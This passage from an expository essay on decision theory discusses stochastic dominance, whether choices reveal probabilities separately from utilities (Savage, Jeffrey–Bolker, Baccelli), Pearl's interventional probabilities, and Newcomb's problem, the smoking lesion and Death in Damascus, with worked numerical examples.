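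Easwaran starts with inference, as Jaynes wanted, but his last step requires the trade-off principle, which holds that a unit of utility gained in a lucky state makes up for a unit lost in an equally probable unlucky one. Buchak's agent denies this, since the unlucky state matters more to her. Easwaran acknowledged the conflict and suspected that a modified trade-off principle would lead to Buchak's theory instead. So his argument avoids the representation theorem but still needs an assumption that plays the same role as independence, and he said he had no conclusive argument for it. He also left open what makes one difference in value as large as another.

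### Dominance as a complete theory

Tarsney proposed dropping any such assumption. On his theory, an option is rationally permissible if and only if no other option stochastically dominates it. In a choice between A and C, either is permissible.

This seems far too permissive, and Tarsney answers that real choices don't occur in isolation. Besides the payoff from the option she chooses, an agent gets a *background payoff* whatever she does. For an investor it might be the rest of her savings, and for someone who wants to do good it might be all the value in the world that doesn't depend on her. The agent is uncertain how large it is, and she cares about the sum of the two payoffs.

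The sure payment of 1 unit raises the chance that the total reaches a given level by about 1 times the density of the background at that level. The coin toss, which adds 3 units with probability 1/2, raises it by about 1.5 times that density. If the density hardly changes over a distance of 3 units, the toss is more likely to reach every level, so it dominates. This fails if the tails of the background distribution fall off too steeply, because the density there changes a lot over 3 units. Tarsney's result covers tails that fall off exponentially or more slowly. For an exponential curve on each side of a central peak, one can calculate that the toss dominates if the middle half of the distribution spans at least about 2.9 units.

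Long shots need a much wider spread. If the toss is replaced with a 1 in 1,000 chance of 1,500 units, which has the same expected value of 1.5, the middle half has to span about 2,400 units before the long shot dominates a sure payment of 1. Tarsney regarded this as the theory's main attraction. The theory requires people to take ordinary favourable gambles but usually lets them decline a tiny chance of an astronomical payoff, which expected value theory would oblige them to take.

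Nuño Sempere, in *Infinite Ethics 101* (2022), called it absurd to leave options unranked whenever neither dominates, and preferred to use dominance only as a backup when expected values fail. The objection is strongest when background uncertainty is small. If only dominance ranked options, an agent who knew almost exactly how much value the rest of the world contained could choose a 51 per cent chance of saving 10 lives over a 50 per cent chance of saving 1,000. It is odd that learning more about distant matters should permit this.

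Tarsney's results also require more than a ranking of outcomes. They assume that the payoff of an act and the background payoff add up to a total, which puts payoffs on a scale where a gain of 3 units is three times a gain of 1. Such a scale is easy to find for money or lives saved. The factory has no such scale for comparing shipping a bad batch with scrapping a good one until someone decides how many scrapped good batches would be as bad as one bad shipment.

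## Whether choices reveal probability and utility separately

Savage's theorem seems to recover a manager's probabilities and utilities from her choices alone. But in his chapter on decision theory, Jaynes noticed something that makes this doubtful. After data $D$, the robot chooses the act $a$ that minimizes

$$\sum_s P(s\mid X)\,P(D\mid sX)\,L(a,s)$$

The robot's choice depends on the prior and the loss only through their product. If one state's prior weight doubles relative to the others and every loss in that state halves, the choice stays the same. Jaynes (1968) wrote in *Prior Probabilities* that once the loss function, the sample and its probabilities are fixed, only the prior is left to decide between admissible acts. If the prior is fixed instead of the loss function, only the loss function is left to decide between them.

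### Three readings of one estimate

Suppose a machine breaks down at random at a steady rate, and the robot wants to estimate $\tau$, the mean time between breakdowns. It has seen five breakdowns in 600 hours. For unknown scales like this one, the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys proposed a prior density proportional to $1/\tau$, which gives the range from 10 to 100 hours the same weight as the range from 100 to 1,000. With squared loss, the robot minimizes

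$$\int \frac{1}{\tau}\,(a-\tau)^2\,P(D\mid\tau)\,d\tau$$

and its best estimate is 150 hours. This integral has three readings.

- The prior is $1/\tau$ and the loss is the squared error.
- The prior is flat and the loss is the squared error divided by $\tau$, so an error of 20 hours matters half as much when the true mean is twice as long.
- The factor is split, with $1/\sqrt\tau$ in the prior and $1/\sqrt\tau$ in the loss.

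All three give 150 hours, while a flat prior with ordinary squared loss gives 200. Jaynes concluded that the Jeffreys prior could be seen as part of the loss. An engineer who rejects $1/\tau$ as a description of her ignorance might still accept the 150-hour estimate, because she cares less about an error of a given size when the machine is reliable.

The readings do differ in the probability that the mean exceeds 200 hours, which is 0.18 on the first and 0.35 on the second. A customer who wants to know how reliable the machine is needs to know which part of the product is the prior, and can't tell that from the robot's estimate.

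### Bets with unequal stakes

The same problem arises when an observer tries to infer a person's beliefs from her bets. Suppose a manager thinks a batch is equally likely to be bad or good. If it is bad, the factory will be short of cash, so each pound will be worth twice as much to her. A bet that pays her £$x$ if the batch is bad and £$y$ if it is good has an expected utility of

$$\tfrac12\cdot2x+\tfrac12\cdot1y=x+\tfrac12y$$

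A second manager thinks the batch is bad with probability 2/3 and values a pound equally in both states. For her, the bet is worth

$$\tfrac23x+\tfrac13y=\tfrac23\left(x+\tfrac12y\right)$$

The second manager's figure is always two thirds of the first manager's, so the two managers rank all bets identically. Each will pay up to £66.67 for a ticket that pays £100 if the batch is bad. By de Finetti's definition, both therefore assign a probability of 2/3 to a bad batch, although the first manager's real probability is 1/2.

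Further evidence doesn't separate them either. Finding a defective widget doubles both managers' odds on a bad batch, to 2 to 1 for the first and 4 to 1 for the second. The first still values a pound twice as much if the batch is bad, so their bets continue to match.

The construction works for any number of states. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, sets it out for an agent with probabilities $p(s)$ and a utility function $u$. Take any other probabilities $q(s)$, as long as neither set gives any state a probability of zero, and let the utility in state $s$ be

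$$u_s(x)=\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}\,u(x)$$

Multiplying by $q(s)$ cancels the denominator, so every act keeps its expected utility. Choices among acts are therefore compatible with any probabilities that give every state a positive probability.

Baccelli also describes a version with two currencies, which goes back to work by Schervish and colleagues. One unit of the first currency buys one unit of the second in state A but only half a unit in state B. Suppose an agent is indifferent between betting on A and betting on B when the prize is in the first currency. An observer who treats the first currency as having constant value will infer that she assigns probability 1/2 to each state. An observer who treats the second currency as constant will infer 1/3 for A and 2/3 for B.

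### Savage's assumption

Savage's theorem gives a unique probability only if each outcome has the same utility in every state. His axioms don't guarantee this, because they restrict only preferences. They require the agent to rank prizes the same way in every state, and to prefer betting on the same event whatever the size of the prize. The first manager meets both conditions, since she always prefers more money and always prefers to bet on "bad". Choices can reveal state-independent preferences but not state-independent utilities, and *Belief identification by proxy* (2023) attributes part of the confusion between the two to their similar names.

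*A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* therefore calls the assumption of constant utility a convention that no choice could refute. *The shape of incomplete preferences* calls it "ultimately arbitrary and untestable". "Arbitrary" seems too strong in some cases. If the prize is £5 and the manager's finances barely depend on the batch, £5 is probably worth about the same to her either way. But that judgment relies on knowing about her finances, and it would be poorly supported if the factory were about to run out of cash. In a 1971 letter to Savage, Robert Aumann described a more extreme case, in which a man's beloved wife is about to have a dangerous operation. The man might prefer to bet on her survival even if he thought her death equally likely, because money would mean little to him without her.

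One could try to restore constant utility by describing outcomes more fully, so that "£100 while short of cash" and "£100 with plenty of cash" become different outcomes. But Savage's method requires the agent to rank acts that attach any outcome to any state, including an act that leaves the factory short of cash because of a bad batch in a state where the batch is good. *Subjective naturalism in decision theory* objects to this requirement, citing an act that leads to nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't. Describing outcomes more fully makes more of these acts impossible.

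### Jeffrey's theory

Richard Jeffrey, the philosopher who disputed that scientists accept and reject hypotheses, avoided impossible acts in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). His theory doesn't divide the world into states, acts and outcomes. Propositions describe all of them, and each proposition $A$ has both a probability $P(A)$ and a *desirability* $V(A)$, which measures how welcome the news that $A$ is true would be. "I accept the batch" has a desirability, and so does "the batch is bad". If $A$ and $B$ can't both be true, the desirability of "A or B" is a weighted average:

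$$V(A\text{ or }B)=\frac{P(A)V(A)+P(B)V(B)}{P(A)+P(B)}$$

For example, someone who would rather visit one museum than another should rank the news that she will visit one of the two below the news that she will visit the one she prefers and above the news that she will visit the other. An agent who ranks propositions in this way doesn't have to consider any that she thinks impossible.

The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved that a ranking of this kind still doesn't determine the probabilities. Set the desirability of a certain truth at zero, and choose a number $k$ for which $1+kV(A)$ is positive for every proposition. Then replace the two functions with

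$$P'(A)=P(A)\,[1+kV(A)],\qquad V'(A)=\frac{V(A)}{1+kV(A)}$$

With $k=1/2$, two exclusive propositions that cover all the possibilities change as follows.

| | Probability | Desirability | New probability | New desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First** | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 2/3 |
| **Second** | 0.5 | −1 | 0.25 | −2 |

The ranking stays the same because $V'(A)$ is larger than $V'(B)$ whenever $V(A)$ is larger than $V(B)$. The new function $P'$ is a probability because it equals $P+kPV$, and both $P$ and $PV$ add up over mutually exclusive propositions. A certain truth also keeps probability 1. The product of probability and desirability doesn't change. In *Representation theorems and the indeterminacy of mental content*, the formula for $V'$ has an extra factor of $1+k$, which only changes the unit and gives desirabilities of 1 and −3 here.

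Abram Demski's LessWrong post *probability is real and value is complex* draws each proposition as an arrow with horizontal coordinate $P$ and vertical coordinate $PV$. Combining exclusive propositions means adding their arrows. An arrow's slope is the proposition's desirability, and tilting or rotating the whole picture preserves the order of the slopes, provided every arrow still points to the right. Demski credits the approach to Scott Garrabrant, who built on a 2009 observation by Vladimir Nesov.

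In Demski's example, an agent can take a left path or a right path through one of two worlds. In L-world, the left path is worth 1 and the right path −1. In R-world, the left path is worth −0.5 and the right path 0.5. The four combinations of path and world are equally probable, so the agent's choice is no evidence about which world it is in. Left has a desirability of 0.25 and right has −0.25. With $k=-1/2$, left is still better, at about 0.29 against −0.22, but the probability of L-world is now 2/7 if the agent goes left and 2/3 if it goes right. A commenter asked how an action could be correlated with a hidden fact. Demski agreed that this was peculiar but thought it followed from Jeffrey's and Bolker's axioms, and that it was "cheating" for Savage's axioms to rule it out.

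The commenter has a point. If someone knows that the two worlds are equally probable whichever path she takes, she has a reason to reject the transformed probabilities, but that reason doesn't appear in her ranking of propositions.

The ambiguity in Jeffrey's theory is much more limited than in Savage's. Once the unit and the zero point are fixed, only the number $k$ is free. Two equally desirable propositions keep the same ratio of probabilities under every transformation, and a proposition with zero desirability keeps its exact probability. If the agent doesn't care how a coin lands, her ranking can therefore show that she thinks heads has a probability of 1/2. The ambiguity disappears if desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, since then no $k$ except zero keeps all the probabilities positive. Asking the agent directly which of two propositions she finds more probable can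 also remove it.

David Lewis argued that choices leave a wider ambiguity about probability and utility. Suppose none of an agent's options depends on whether unseen emeralds are green or blue. Within each option, one can move all the probability to worlds where they are blue and adjust the desirabilities so that the option's value stays the same. An agent with these new probabilities and desirabilities would be certain that unseen emeralds are blue but make the same choices. A bet on the emeralds' colour would expose the difference, but only if that bet were among the agent's options.

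### Evidence that separates the two

One response is to give up the idea that belief and desire are separate. A commenter on Demski's post thought it was meant to make it obvious that probability and utility are "inextricably intertwined". The commenter compared the transformation to the common practice in finance of pricing assets with *risk-neutral probabilities*, which already include how much investors value money in each state. The first manager's 2/3 is one such probability. Demski replied that an agent could have an expected value for every event without those values being expectations of a utility function.

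Jaynes also considered merging the prior and the loss into one function. He decided against it because they play different roles in practice and because priors have better foundations.

The manager can choose between bets on this batch using only the product of probability and stake. But she needs the probability by itself if a toymaker asks how likely the batch is to be bad, or if a loan makes cash equally useful to her in both states. With such a loan, the first manager would no longer care which state she bet on, while the second would still prefer to bet on "bad".

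The robot's beliefs can be read from its memory, which holds the probability and the loss as separate numbers. Economists have looked for evidence that could separate the two in people. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) notes that the proposed solutions all need data beyond choices among acts. *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences* (2021) uses the preferences an agent would have after learning that various events had occurred. Some remedies reintroduce the arbitrariness. According to *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000), one well-known system depends on an auxiliary probability that the analyst picks arbitrarily, though another gives a unique answer.

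A different approach uses cases where the agent can influence the state. Suppose each manager could make a bad batch slightly more likely, and someone raises her payment by £1 in both states. The second manager's incentive to interfere stays the same, because the extra pound is worth the same to her in both states. The first manager's incentive grows, because the pound is worth more to her if the batch is bad. The change in incentive shows how the value of a pound differs between the states, and adjusting her bets for that difference reveals her probability. Jacques Drèze and others concluded that choices can identify beliefs only when the agent can influence the state.

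Baccelli disputes this and argues that theories other than expected utility are less exposed to the problem. Buchak's theory suggests why. If each manager follows it with $r(p)=p^2$, she gives extra weight to whichever state leaves her worse off. The worse state switches when £$y$ is twice £$x$ for the first manager, and when the two payments are equal for the second. An observer could find each manager's switching point from how she trades one payment against the other, but only by assuming that she follows Buchak's theory, which is itself a claim about her psychology.

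The simplest evidence is what people say. Paying them for accuracy doesn't help. If the first manager is fined in pounds in proportion to the square of her error, she will report 2/3, because the fine matters more to her when the batch is bad. Without money at stake, she has no such reason to distort her answer, but she also has little reason to be careful. Robert Nau accepted this and held that true probability makes sense only as a basic concept that people reveal through unsupported verbal reports.

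*Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) mentions and rejects an early view that beliefs have no meaning outside a model of choice. The rejection seems right. The first manager can explain why she thinks the batch is equally likely to be bad or good by describing the machines and widgets, while her reasons for valuing cash concern the factory's bills. If her information is symmetrical enough for Jaynes's principle of indifference to apply, the principle also gives a probability that doesn't depend on her bets. It helps least in cases like $1/\tau$, where people disagree about which prior represents ignorance.

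### Similar loss functions and conflict

When Jaynes contrasted priors with losses, he also claimed that people with similar loss functions want the same things and so are in contention. The LessWrong post *We Are Less Wrong than E. T. Jaynes on Loss Functions* objects that this holds only for selfish goals. Two people who each want food for themselves may compete for it, but two agents that both want as many paperclips as possible to exist, no matter who makes them, have good reason to cooperate.

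Commenters replied that Jaynes was writing about people, who are mostly selfish. Others pointed out that even selfish people with the same utility function can trade, as when one has two left shoes and the other has two right shoes. Much of the dispute is about what "similar" means. If loss functions specify whose hunger counts, the two hungry people have different loss functions. The objection is still correct about Jaynes's general statement, since people often share goals that aren't about themselves.

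People with different priors can bet with each other, so the other half of his contrast, that they can't get along, is also too simple. Suppose a colleague gives each state a probability of 1/2 and values money equally in both. He agrees to pay the manager £60 if the batch is bad, and she agrees to pay him £80 if it is good. Both expect to gain, whichever of the two managers she is. The first manager agrees with him on the probabilities and is buying insurance against a shortage of cash. The second is betting against him, and no single probability for a bad batch would give both of them an expected profit.

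## Which probability of an outcome, given an act

In the warehouse, a bad batch stays bad whatever the robot decides. But many acts, such as taking medicine or studying for an exam, are meant to change the state of nature. Jaynes held that probability as logic can handle these decisions without modification, as long as the robot lets the probability of a state depend on the act as well as on the data.

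His algorithm as it stands uses the same posterior for every act. *An Adaption of the Jaynes Decision Algorithm*, a short note, adds a factor for the probability that act $a$ turns an initial state $s$ into a final state $s'$:

$$E(L\mid a)=\sum_{s,s'}L(a,s')\,P(s'\mid a\,s)\,P(s\mid DX)$$

Suppose every accepted batch goes through a sorting line that turns nine out of ten bad batches into good ones. If a batch has a 0.2 probability of being bad before sorting, and shipping a bad batch has a loss of 10, sorting reduces the expected loss of accepting from 2 to 0.2. Rejecting still has an expected loss of 0.8, so the robot should now accept.

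By the product rule, the last factor in the formula should be $P(s\mid a\,DX)$, the probability of the initial state given the data *and the act*. The note leaves out the act, and so assumes that the probability is the same without it. The two probabilities can differ, as with the "accepted" stamp on a box.

### One table of patients and two answers

Suppose that half the patients with a disease have a mild form and half have a severe form. Doctors treat 20 per cent of the mild cases and 80 per cent of the severe ones.

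| | Share of all patients | Probability of recovery |
|---|---|---|
| **Mild, treated** | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| **Mild, untreated** | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| **Severe, treated** | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| **Severe, untreated** | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Treated patients do better than untreated ones in both groups. But overall, only half of the treated patients recover, compared with 70 per cent of untreated ones, because most of the treated patients have the severe form. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

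A new patient arrives, and the doctor can't yet tell which form she has. If severity comes first and doctors respond to it, treating this patient won't change her severity. Her probability of recovery is

$$0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.4=0.65$$

with treatment and 0.55 without it, so the doctor should treat her. But suppose instead that the treatment itself often brings on the severe form. Then treating the patient gives her an 80 per cent chance of severe illness, and her probability of recovery is

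$$0.2\times0.9+0.8\times0.4=0.5$$

with treatment and 0.7 without it. The doctor should leave her alone.

Both stories fit the table exactly. The table gives the probability of every combination of severity, treatment and recovery, and therefore every conditional probability among them. But it doesn't determine which story is true, and adding a million similar patients wouldn't change that.

### Interventional probability

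The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for the difference. $P(r\mid t)$ is the probability of recovery on learning that a patient had the treatment. $P(r\mid do(t))$, an *interventional probability*, is the probability of recovery if an outside intervention gives the patient the treatment.

Spohn, in *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion*, explains how Pearl calculates it. One draws a graph with an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly influences. The joint probability is then a product with one factor per variable, conditional on the variables whose arrows point to it. If severity comes first, this gives

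$$P(s,t,r)=P(s)\,P(t\mid s)\,P(r\mid s,t)$$

An agent who sets the treatment herself overrides whatever usually causes it. Pearl therefore deletes the factor for treatment and keeps the rest:

$$P(r\mid do(t))=\sum_s P(s)\,P(r\mid s,t)$$

This is the calculation that gave 0.65. If treatment causes severity, the factors are $P(t)$, $P(s\mid t)$ and $P(r\mid s,t)$. Deleting $P(t)$ leaves the ordinary conditional probability, which is 0.5.

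A randomized trial does the same thing physically. If a coin flip decides who gets the treatment, severity no longer influences who is treated, and the observed recovery rates match the interventional probabilities.

Even in the severity-first story, 0.65 is correct only if nothing else influences both treatment and recovery. If doctors are also more likely to treat younger patients, and younger patients recover more easily, the calculation must include age as well. Spohn proved that an arrow between two variables in a small graph may come from a common cause that appears only in a larger graph.

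Data can rule out some graphs, because a graph usually implies that certain variables are independent once others are known. Here both graphs connect every pair of the three variables, so neither implies any independence that the data could contradict. Knowing the order of events would help, since in Spohn's theory temporal order and the probabilities together determine the direct causes among a given set of variables.

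### Causal knowledge as background information

A follower of Jaynes can accept Pearl's calculation without adding a new kind of probability, by including the causal assumptions in the background information. The rates in the table describe patients whose doctors chose treatments in the usual way, but the new patient's doctor is choosing without knowing how severe the illness is. Let $X'$ be the information that severity comes before treatment and that this doctor's choice doesn't depend on it. Then treatment is no evidence of severity, so $P(s\mid tX')=P(s\mid X')$, and the product rule gives 0.65. The statistician Philip Dawid has developed a similar theory of causal inference, which adds a variable for whether a treatment arose naturally or someone imposed it.

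This reply agrees with Jaynes's view that conditional probability expresses a logical connection and not a physical influence. If someone draws two balls from an urn without replacing the first, learning that the second was red changes the probability that the first was red. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives a similar example, in which one toss of a coin with an unknown bias is evidence about the next toss but has no effect on it. Someone who reads conditional probabilities this way shouldn't expect $P(\text{outcome}\mid\text{act})$ to measure what the act brings about, unless the background information ensures that it does.

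So Jaynes was right that the rules can stay as they are. But the information in $X'$ is a further input, like the prior, and the robot can't get it from the table, from symmetry or from maximum entropy.

The reply also assumes that the agent knows how her choice came about. For the doctor this is easy, because she knows she hasn't seen the test results. In some problems, the dispute is over what the agent should believe about the causes of her choice.

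### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick published the best-known problem of this kind in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box that holds \$1,000 and an opaque box that holds either \$1 million or nothing. She can take only the opaque box or both boxes. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that she would take only that box, and has left it empty if it predicted that she would take both. The agent knows all this. Suppose the predictor is right for 99 per cent of people who take only the opaque box and 99 per cent of people who take both, and that each additional dollar is worth the same to the agent.

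*Evidential decision theory* weights outcomes by their probabilities conditional on the act, which is Jeffrey's formula for desirability applied to acts:

$$V(\text{one box})=0.99\times1{,}000{,}000=990{,}000$$

$$V(\text{both})=0.01\times1{,}001{,}000+0.99\times1{,}000=11{,}000$$

The agent should take one box. An accuracy of just over 50.05 per cent would be enough for this result.

*Causal decision theory* weights outcomes by how probable the act would make them. The agent's choice can't affect the prediction, so the probability that the opaque box is full is the same number $f$ for both acts:

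$$U(\text{one box})=1{,}000{,}000f$$

$$U(\text{both})=1{,}000{,}000f+1{,}000$$

Taking both boxes is better by 1,000 whatever $f$ is.

There are several ways to define these causal weights. Robert Stalnaker suggested one in a 1972 letter to David Lewis, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in 1978. It uses the probability of a conditional such as "if I took one box, the prediction would have been one box". This definition can fail for acts with chancy outcomes, because when a coin isn't tossed, it may be neither true that it would land heads if tossed nor true that it would land tails. Brian Skyrms and Lewis avoided such conditionals. Skyrms's version lists the possibilities that the agent can't influence, evaluates the act under each, and averages the results, weighted by the possibilities' unconditional probabilities. The adapted version of Jaynes's algorithm has the same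 form, provided that its initial states include everything relevant that the act can't influence. Its author in effect chose causal decision theory by leaving the act out of the last factor.

Both theories obey the rules of probability. Suppose the agent gives each of her two acts a probability of 1/2 before she decides. These are her probabilities for each combination of act and contents.

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
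|---|---|---|
| **Takes one box** | 0.495 | 0.005 |
| **Takes both** | 0.005 | 0.495 |

The entries add up to 1. The probability of a full box is 0.99 given that she takes one box, 0.01 given that she takes both, and 0.5 overall. An evidential agent and a causal agent can agree on all three figures, but the evidential agent uses the first two to choose and the causal agent uses the third. Cox's consistency requirements and de Finetti's sure-loss test apply to the figures themselves, so they don't determine which ones an agent should use as weights.

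### The arguments for one box and for two

The best argument for taking one box is that people who do so end up richer. About 99 in a hundred of them get \$1 million, while about 99 in a hundred of those who take both boxes get \$1,000. The agent knows this before she chooses and has no reason to think she is an exception.

Causal decision theorists reply that the predictor rewards people for being irrational. Most people who took both boxes had an empty opaque box, so taking it alone would have left them with nothing. Among people whose opaque box was full, those who took both also got \$1,000 more than those who took only the opaque box.

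Suppose a friend of the agent can see into the opaque box. Whether it is full or empty, the friend would want her to take both boxes. She knows what this better-informed friend would advise, so it seems perverse not to follow the advice. This argument is powerful, but it works only because her choice doesn't influence the contents of the box. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he will pass or fail, so he shouldn't study. He ignores that studying makes him more likely to pass.

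Taking both boxes is hardest to defend when the predictor can't be wrong. Howard Sobel argued that perfect accuracy changes nothing, since the contents still don't depend on the choice. But the agent is then certain that she won't get \$1,001,000, and her argument for taking both still relies on what she would get if the box were full.

Some causal decision theorists accept part of the argument from wealth. They agree that a person who expects to meet the predictor should cultivate a disposition to take one box, because the disposition will influence the prediction, but they hold that taking one box is irrational when the time comes. The two sides therefore disagree about someone already standing in front of the boxes, and the friend's advice seems the better guide to what her choice can still achieve.

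The same conflict arises without a predictor. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two isolated people does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. If they know that they think alike, each person's cooperation is strong evidence that the other will cooperate, although neither can influence the other.

### Smoking and self-knowledge

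In the 1950s the statistician R. A. Fisher urged people to consider whether a gene might cause both smoking and lung cancer. Smoking does cause cancer, but Fisher's hypothesis is a useful test case. Jeffrey built a numerical example from it in a later chapter, *Decision*. A smoker has the bad version of the gene with probability 0.3. Smokers with the bad version continue smoking with probability 0.9 and get cancer with probability 0.2. For those with the good version, these probabilities are 0.5 and 0.01.

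Her probability of cancer is then 0.093 given that she continues and 0.025 given that she quits. With the utilities Jeffrey chose, quitting comes out 1.8 points better. But continuing would be 4.2 points better if she were certain she had the bad version, and 4.96 points better if she were certain she had the good one. Quitting comes out ahead only because it would be evidence that she has the good version.

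Ellery Eells argued that evidential decision theory doesn't lead to quitting here. The gene can influence her choice only through her beliefs and desires. If she already knows she wants to smoke, smoking gives her no further evidence about the gene. By the same reasoning, an evidential agent should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem if she knows her beliefs and desires and the predictor's success depends only on them. Lewis replied that this defence works at most for people who know themselves perfectly, and that decision theory should also apply to people who don't.

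Jeffrey had a different objection to such problems. "The predictor is right 99 per cent of the time" could mean that 99 per cent of people who take one box find it full. It could also mean that 99 per cent of people with a full box take only that one. If the agent accepts both figures, and also that 1 per cent of people who take both find a full box, Bayes' theorem fixes her odds of taking one box:

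$$\frac{P(\text{one box})}{P(\text{both})}=\frac{0.99\times0.01}{0.01\times0.99}=1$$

She can never become more than half sure that she will take one box, so she can never decide to. The objection doesn't rule out the problem as stated above, which fixes only how often the predictor is right given each choice. When she becomes 90 per cent sure that she will take one box, the probability that she will do so given a full box rises to about 0.999.

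Jeffrey also tried to define causal belief by how probabilities change during deliberation, a suggestion he shared with Frank Arntzenius. On this proposal, an agent treats an act as a cause if the probabilities of the effect given the act and given the alternative both stay constant as the act itself becomes more or less probable. An agent who holds the figures of 0.99 and 0.01 fixed while she deliberates therefore counts as treating her choice as a cause of the money, even though she may be quite certain that the predictor filled the box yesterday. So the test seems to classify a stable correlation as influence in a case where the difference matters.

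### Probabilities for one's own acts

De Finetti's betting prices don't measure an agent's probabilities for her own acts. Suppose a ticket pays £100 if she raises her left hand in the next minute. She could pay £99 for it and then raise her hand, so the price doesn't show how probable she considered that act before someone offered her the ticket.

In 1977 Spohn stated the principle that a decision model shouldn't contain the agent's probabilities for the acts she is choosing between. He found this principle more or less explicit in most earlier decision theory, and Isaac Levi defended it with the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". A model that follows the principle has a separate probability distribution over everything else for each possible act. Pearl's method of deleting factors produces these distributions.

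Evidential decision theory has trouble when an agent is certain about her own acts. Calculating $P(s\mid a)$ from the product rule requires dividing by $P(a)$. If she is certain that she won't take both boxes, $P(a)$ is zero for taking both, so the rule doesn't determine $P(s\mid a)$ and she can't compare that act with the one she will take.

One remedy is to treat conditional probabilities as basic, so that they are defined even when $P(a)$ is zero. But then the rules place hardly any limits on what she believes about acts she has ruled out. She might believe that a safe bridge would collapse under her, so avoid it and never find out she was wrong.

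Another is to suppose that there is always some chance her hand will slip, which gives every act a small positive probability. The answer then depends on what causes the slips. Suppose the predictor detects her settled intention with 99 per cent accuracy but can't foresee slips. If she intends to take one box, the opaque box is full with probability 0.99 even if she takes both by accident. Taking both is worth 991,000 and taking one is worth 990,000. An evidential agent who reasons this way will want to take both, so her intention to take one box isn't stable. If the predictor could foresee slips, the recommendation would be to take one box.

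Causal decision theory also has this difficulty. To calculate the effect of treating a mild case, the doctor needs the recovery rate of mild cases that received the treatment. If no doctor would ever treat one, the joint distribution doesn't supply this rate, and she has to get it elsewhere.

### Death in Damascus

A causal agent has more serious trouble with problems in which her probability for an act affects the act's value. In an example that Gibbard and Harper based on an old story, a man in Damascus learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. He can stay or travel to Aleppo. Death has already chosen a city by predicting where the man will be, and the man will die only if they are in the same city.

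Suppose Death predicts correctly 99 per cent of the time, and the man gives survival a utility of 100 and dying a utility of 0. Let $p$ be his probability that he will go to Aleppo. His probability that Death is waiting there is then $0.99p+0.01(1-p)$, or $0.01+0.98p$. Since his journey can't change Death's plans, the causal expected utilities are

$$U(\text{Aleppo})=99-98p,\qquad U(\text{Damascus})=1+98p$$

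| Probability of going to Aleppo | Value of Aleppo | Value of Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 99 | 1 |
| **0.25** | 74.5 | 25.5 |
| **0.5** | 50 | 50 |
| **0.75** | 25.5 | 74.5 |
| **1** | 1 | 99 |

When the man is sure that he will stay, leaving looks far better, but as he comes to expect that he will leave, staying looks better. Only his expectation about what he will do has changed, since he has no new evidence about Death.

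Skyrms and others suggested that a causal agent should keep adjusting her probabilities until the options are equally good. Here this happens only at $p=1/2$, or at about 0.45 if the trip to Aleppo makes going there worse by 10 units. As soon as the man leans further towards either city, the other becomes more attractive. But he has to go somewhere, and at the point of balance causal decision theory doesn't tell him which city to pick.

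An evidential agent doesn't keep changing her mind. She values each city at 1, because she will probably die in whichever she chooses. If making the trip lowers the value of leaving by 10 units, she stays in Damascus.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed turned a version of the case into an objection to causal decision theory. Suppose someone offers to sell the man a coin whose result Death can't predict. If he lets the coin decide, he will survive with probability 1/2 instead of 1/100. But if he follows causal decision theory, he won't pay anything for it. Whatever probability he gives to Death being in Aleppo, one of the two cities offers him at least an even chance by his own calculation, so the coin is never strictly better than choosing that city. This seems worse than leaving \$1,000 behind in Newcomb's problem, because he passes up a cheap way to make his survival much more likely.

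The man's probabilities are coherent at every value of $p$, so probability theory does not determine his choice or give him a reason to stop deliberating at any particular point.

### Spohn's reflexive account

Spohn had defended taking both boxes since 1976, but he came to feel that complaining about a predictor rewarding irrationality "sounds self-pitying". He then argued that causal decision theory, properly applied, recommends taking one box.

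He introduced the idea with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers you \$10,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you ill for a few hours. A brain scanner will check your intention at midnight, and the money doesn't depend on whether you drink. By noon the scan will be over, so you will have no reason to drink. You can foresee this, so it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to drink.

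An ordinary causal graph for this problem contains the act of drinking but not the decision to drink. Spohn adds the decision as a separate variable, with arrows to both the scanner's reading and the act. Deciding tonight to drink causes both the reading that earns the money and the act of drinking tomorrow. If you can't choose the money without the drinking, and \$10,000 matters more to you than avoiding a few hours of illness, you should decide to drink.

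Spohn proposed that in Newcomb's problem, the agent's decision likewise causes both the prediction and the act. Deciding to take one box then gives the opaque box a 99 per cent chance of being full, so the causal expected utilities are 990,000 for taking one box and 11,000 for taking both, the same as in evidential decision theory. No influence runs backwards in time. If the decision is left out of the graph, the act seems to cause the prediction, but only because their common cause is missing.

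Eells drew a different graph, in which some earlier factor causes both the prediction and the decision. The decision then has no effect on the money, so the agent should take both boxes. As with the patients, two causal graphs fit the same 99 per cent but support opposite acts. Spohn illustrated the contrast with smoking. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, someone who has the desire may as well smoke. If the desire itself caused cancer by some other route, a rational person would try not to have it.

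Spohn admitted that timing is the weak point. The agent usually hears about the boxes only after the predictor has acted, so it is hard to see how her decision could have come first. He answered that she may have been committed to taking one box all along and may discover this by deliberating, much as people have always believed that there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having thought about it. Jeffrey had similarly held that Fisher's smoker is trying to find out how her mind is already made up.

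This is plausible for some people and some decisions. But being decided, in Spohn's sense, includes refusing to reconsider. Someone who could still change her mind in front of the boxes would gain \$1,000 by doing so, and people often abandon firm plans. Spohn's argument is therefore good advice for an agent who can settle the matter before the prediction, but it doesn't show that someone still undecided afterwards should take one box.

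### What counts as a decision problem

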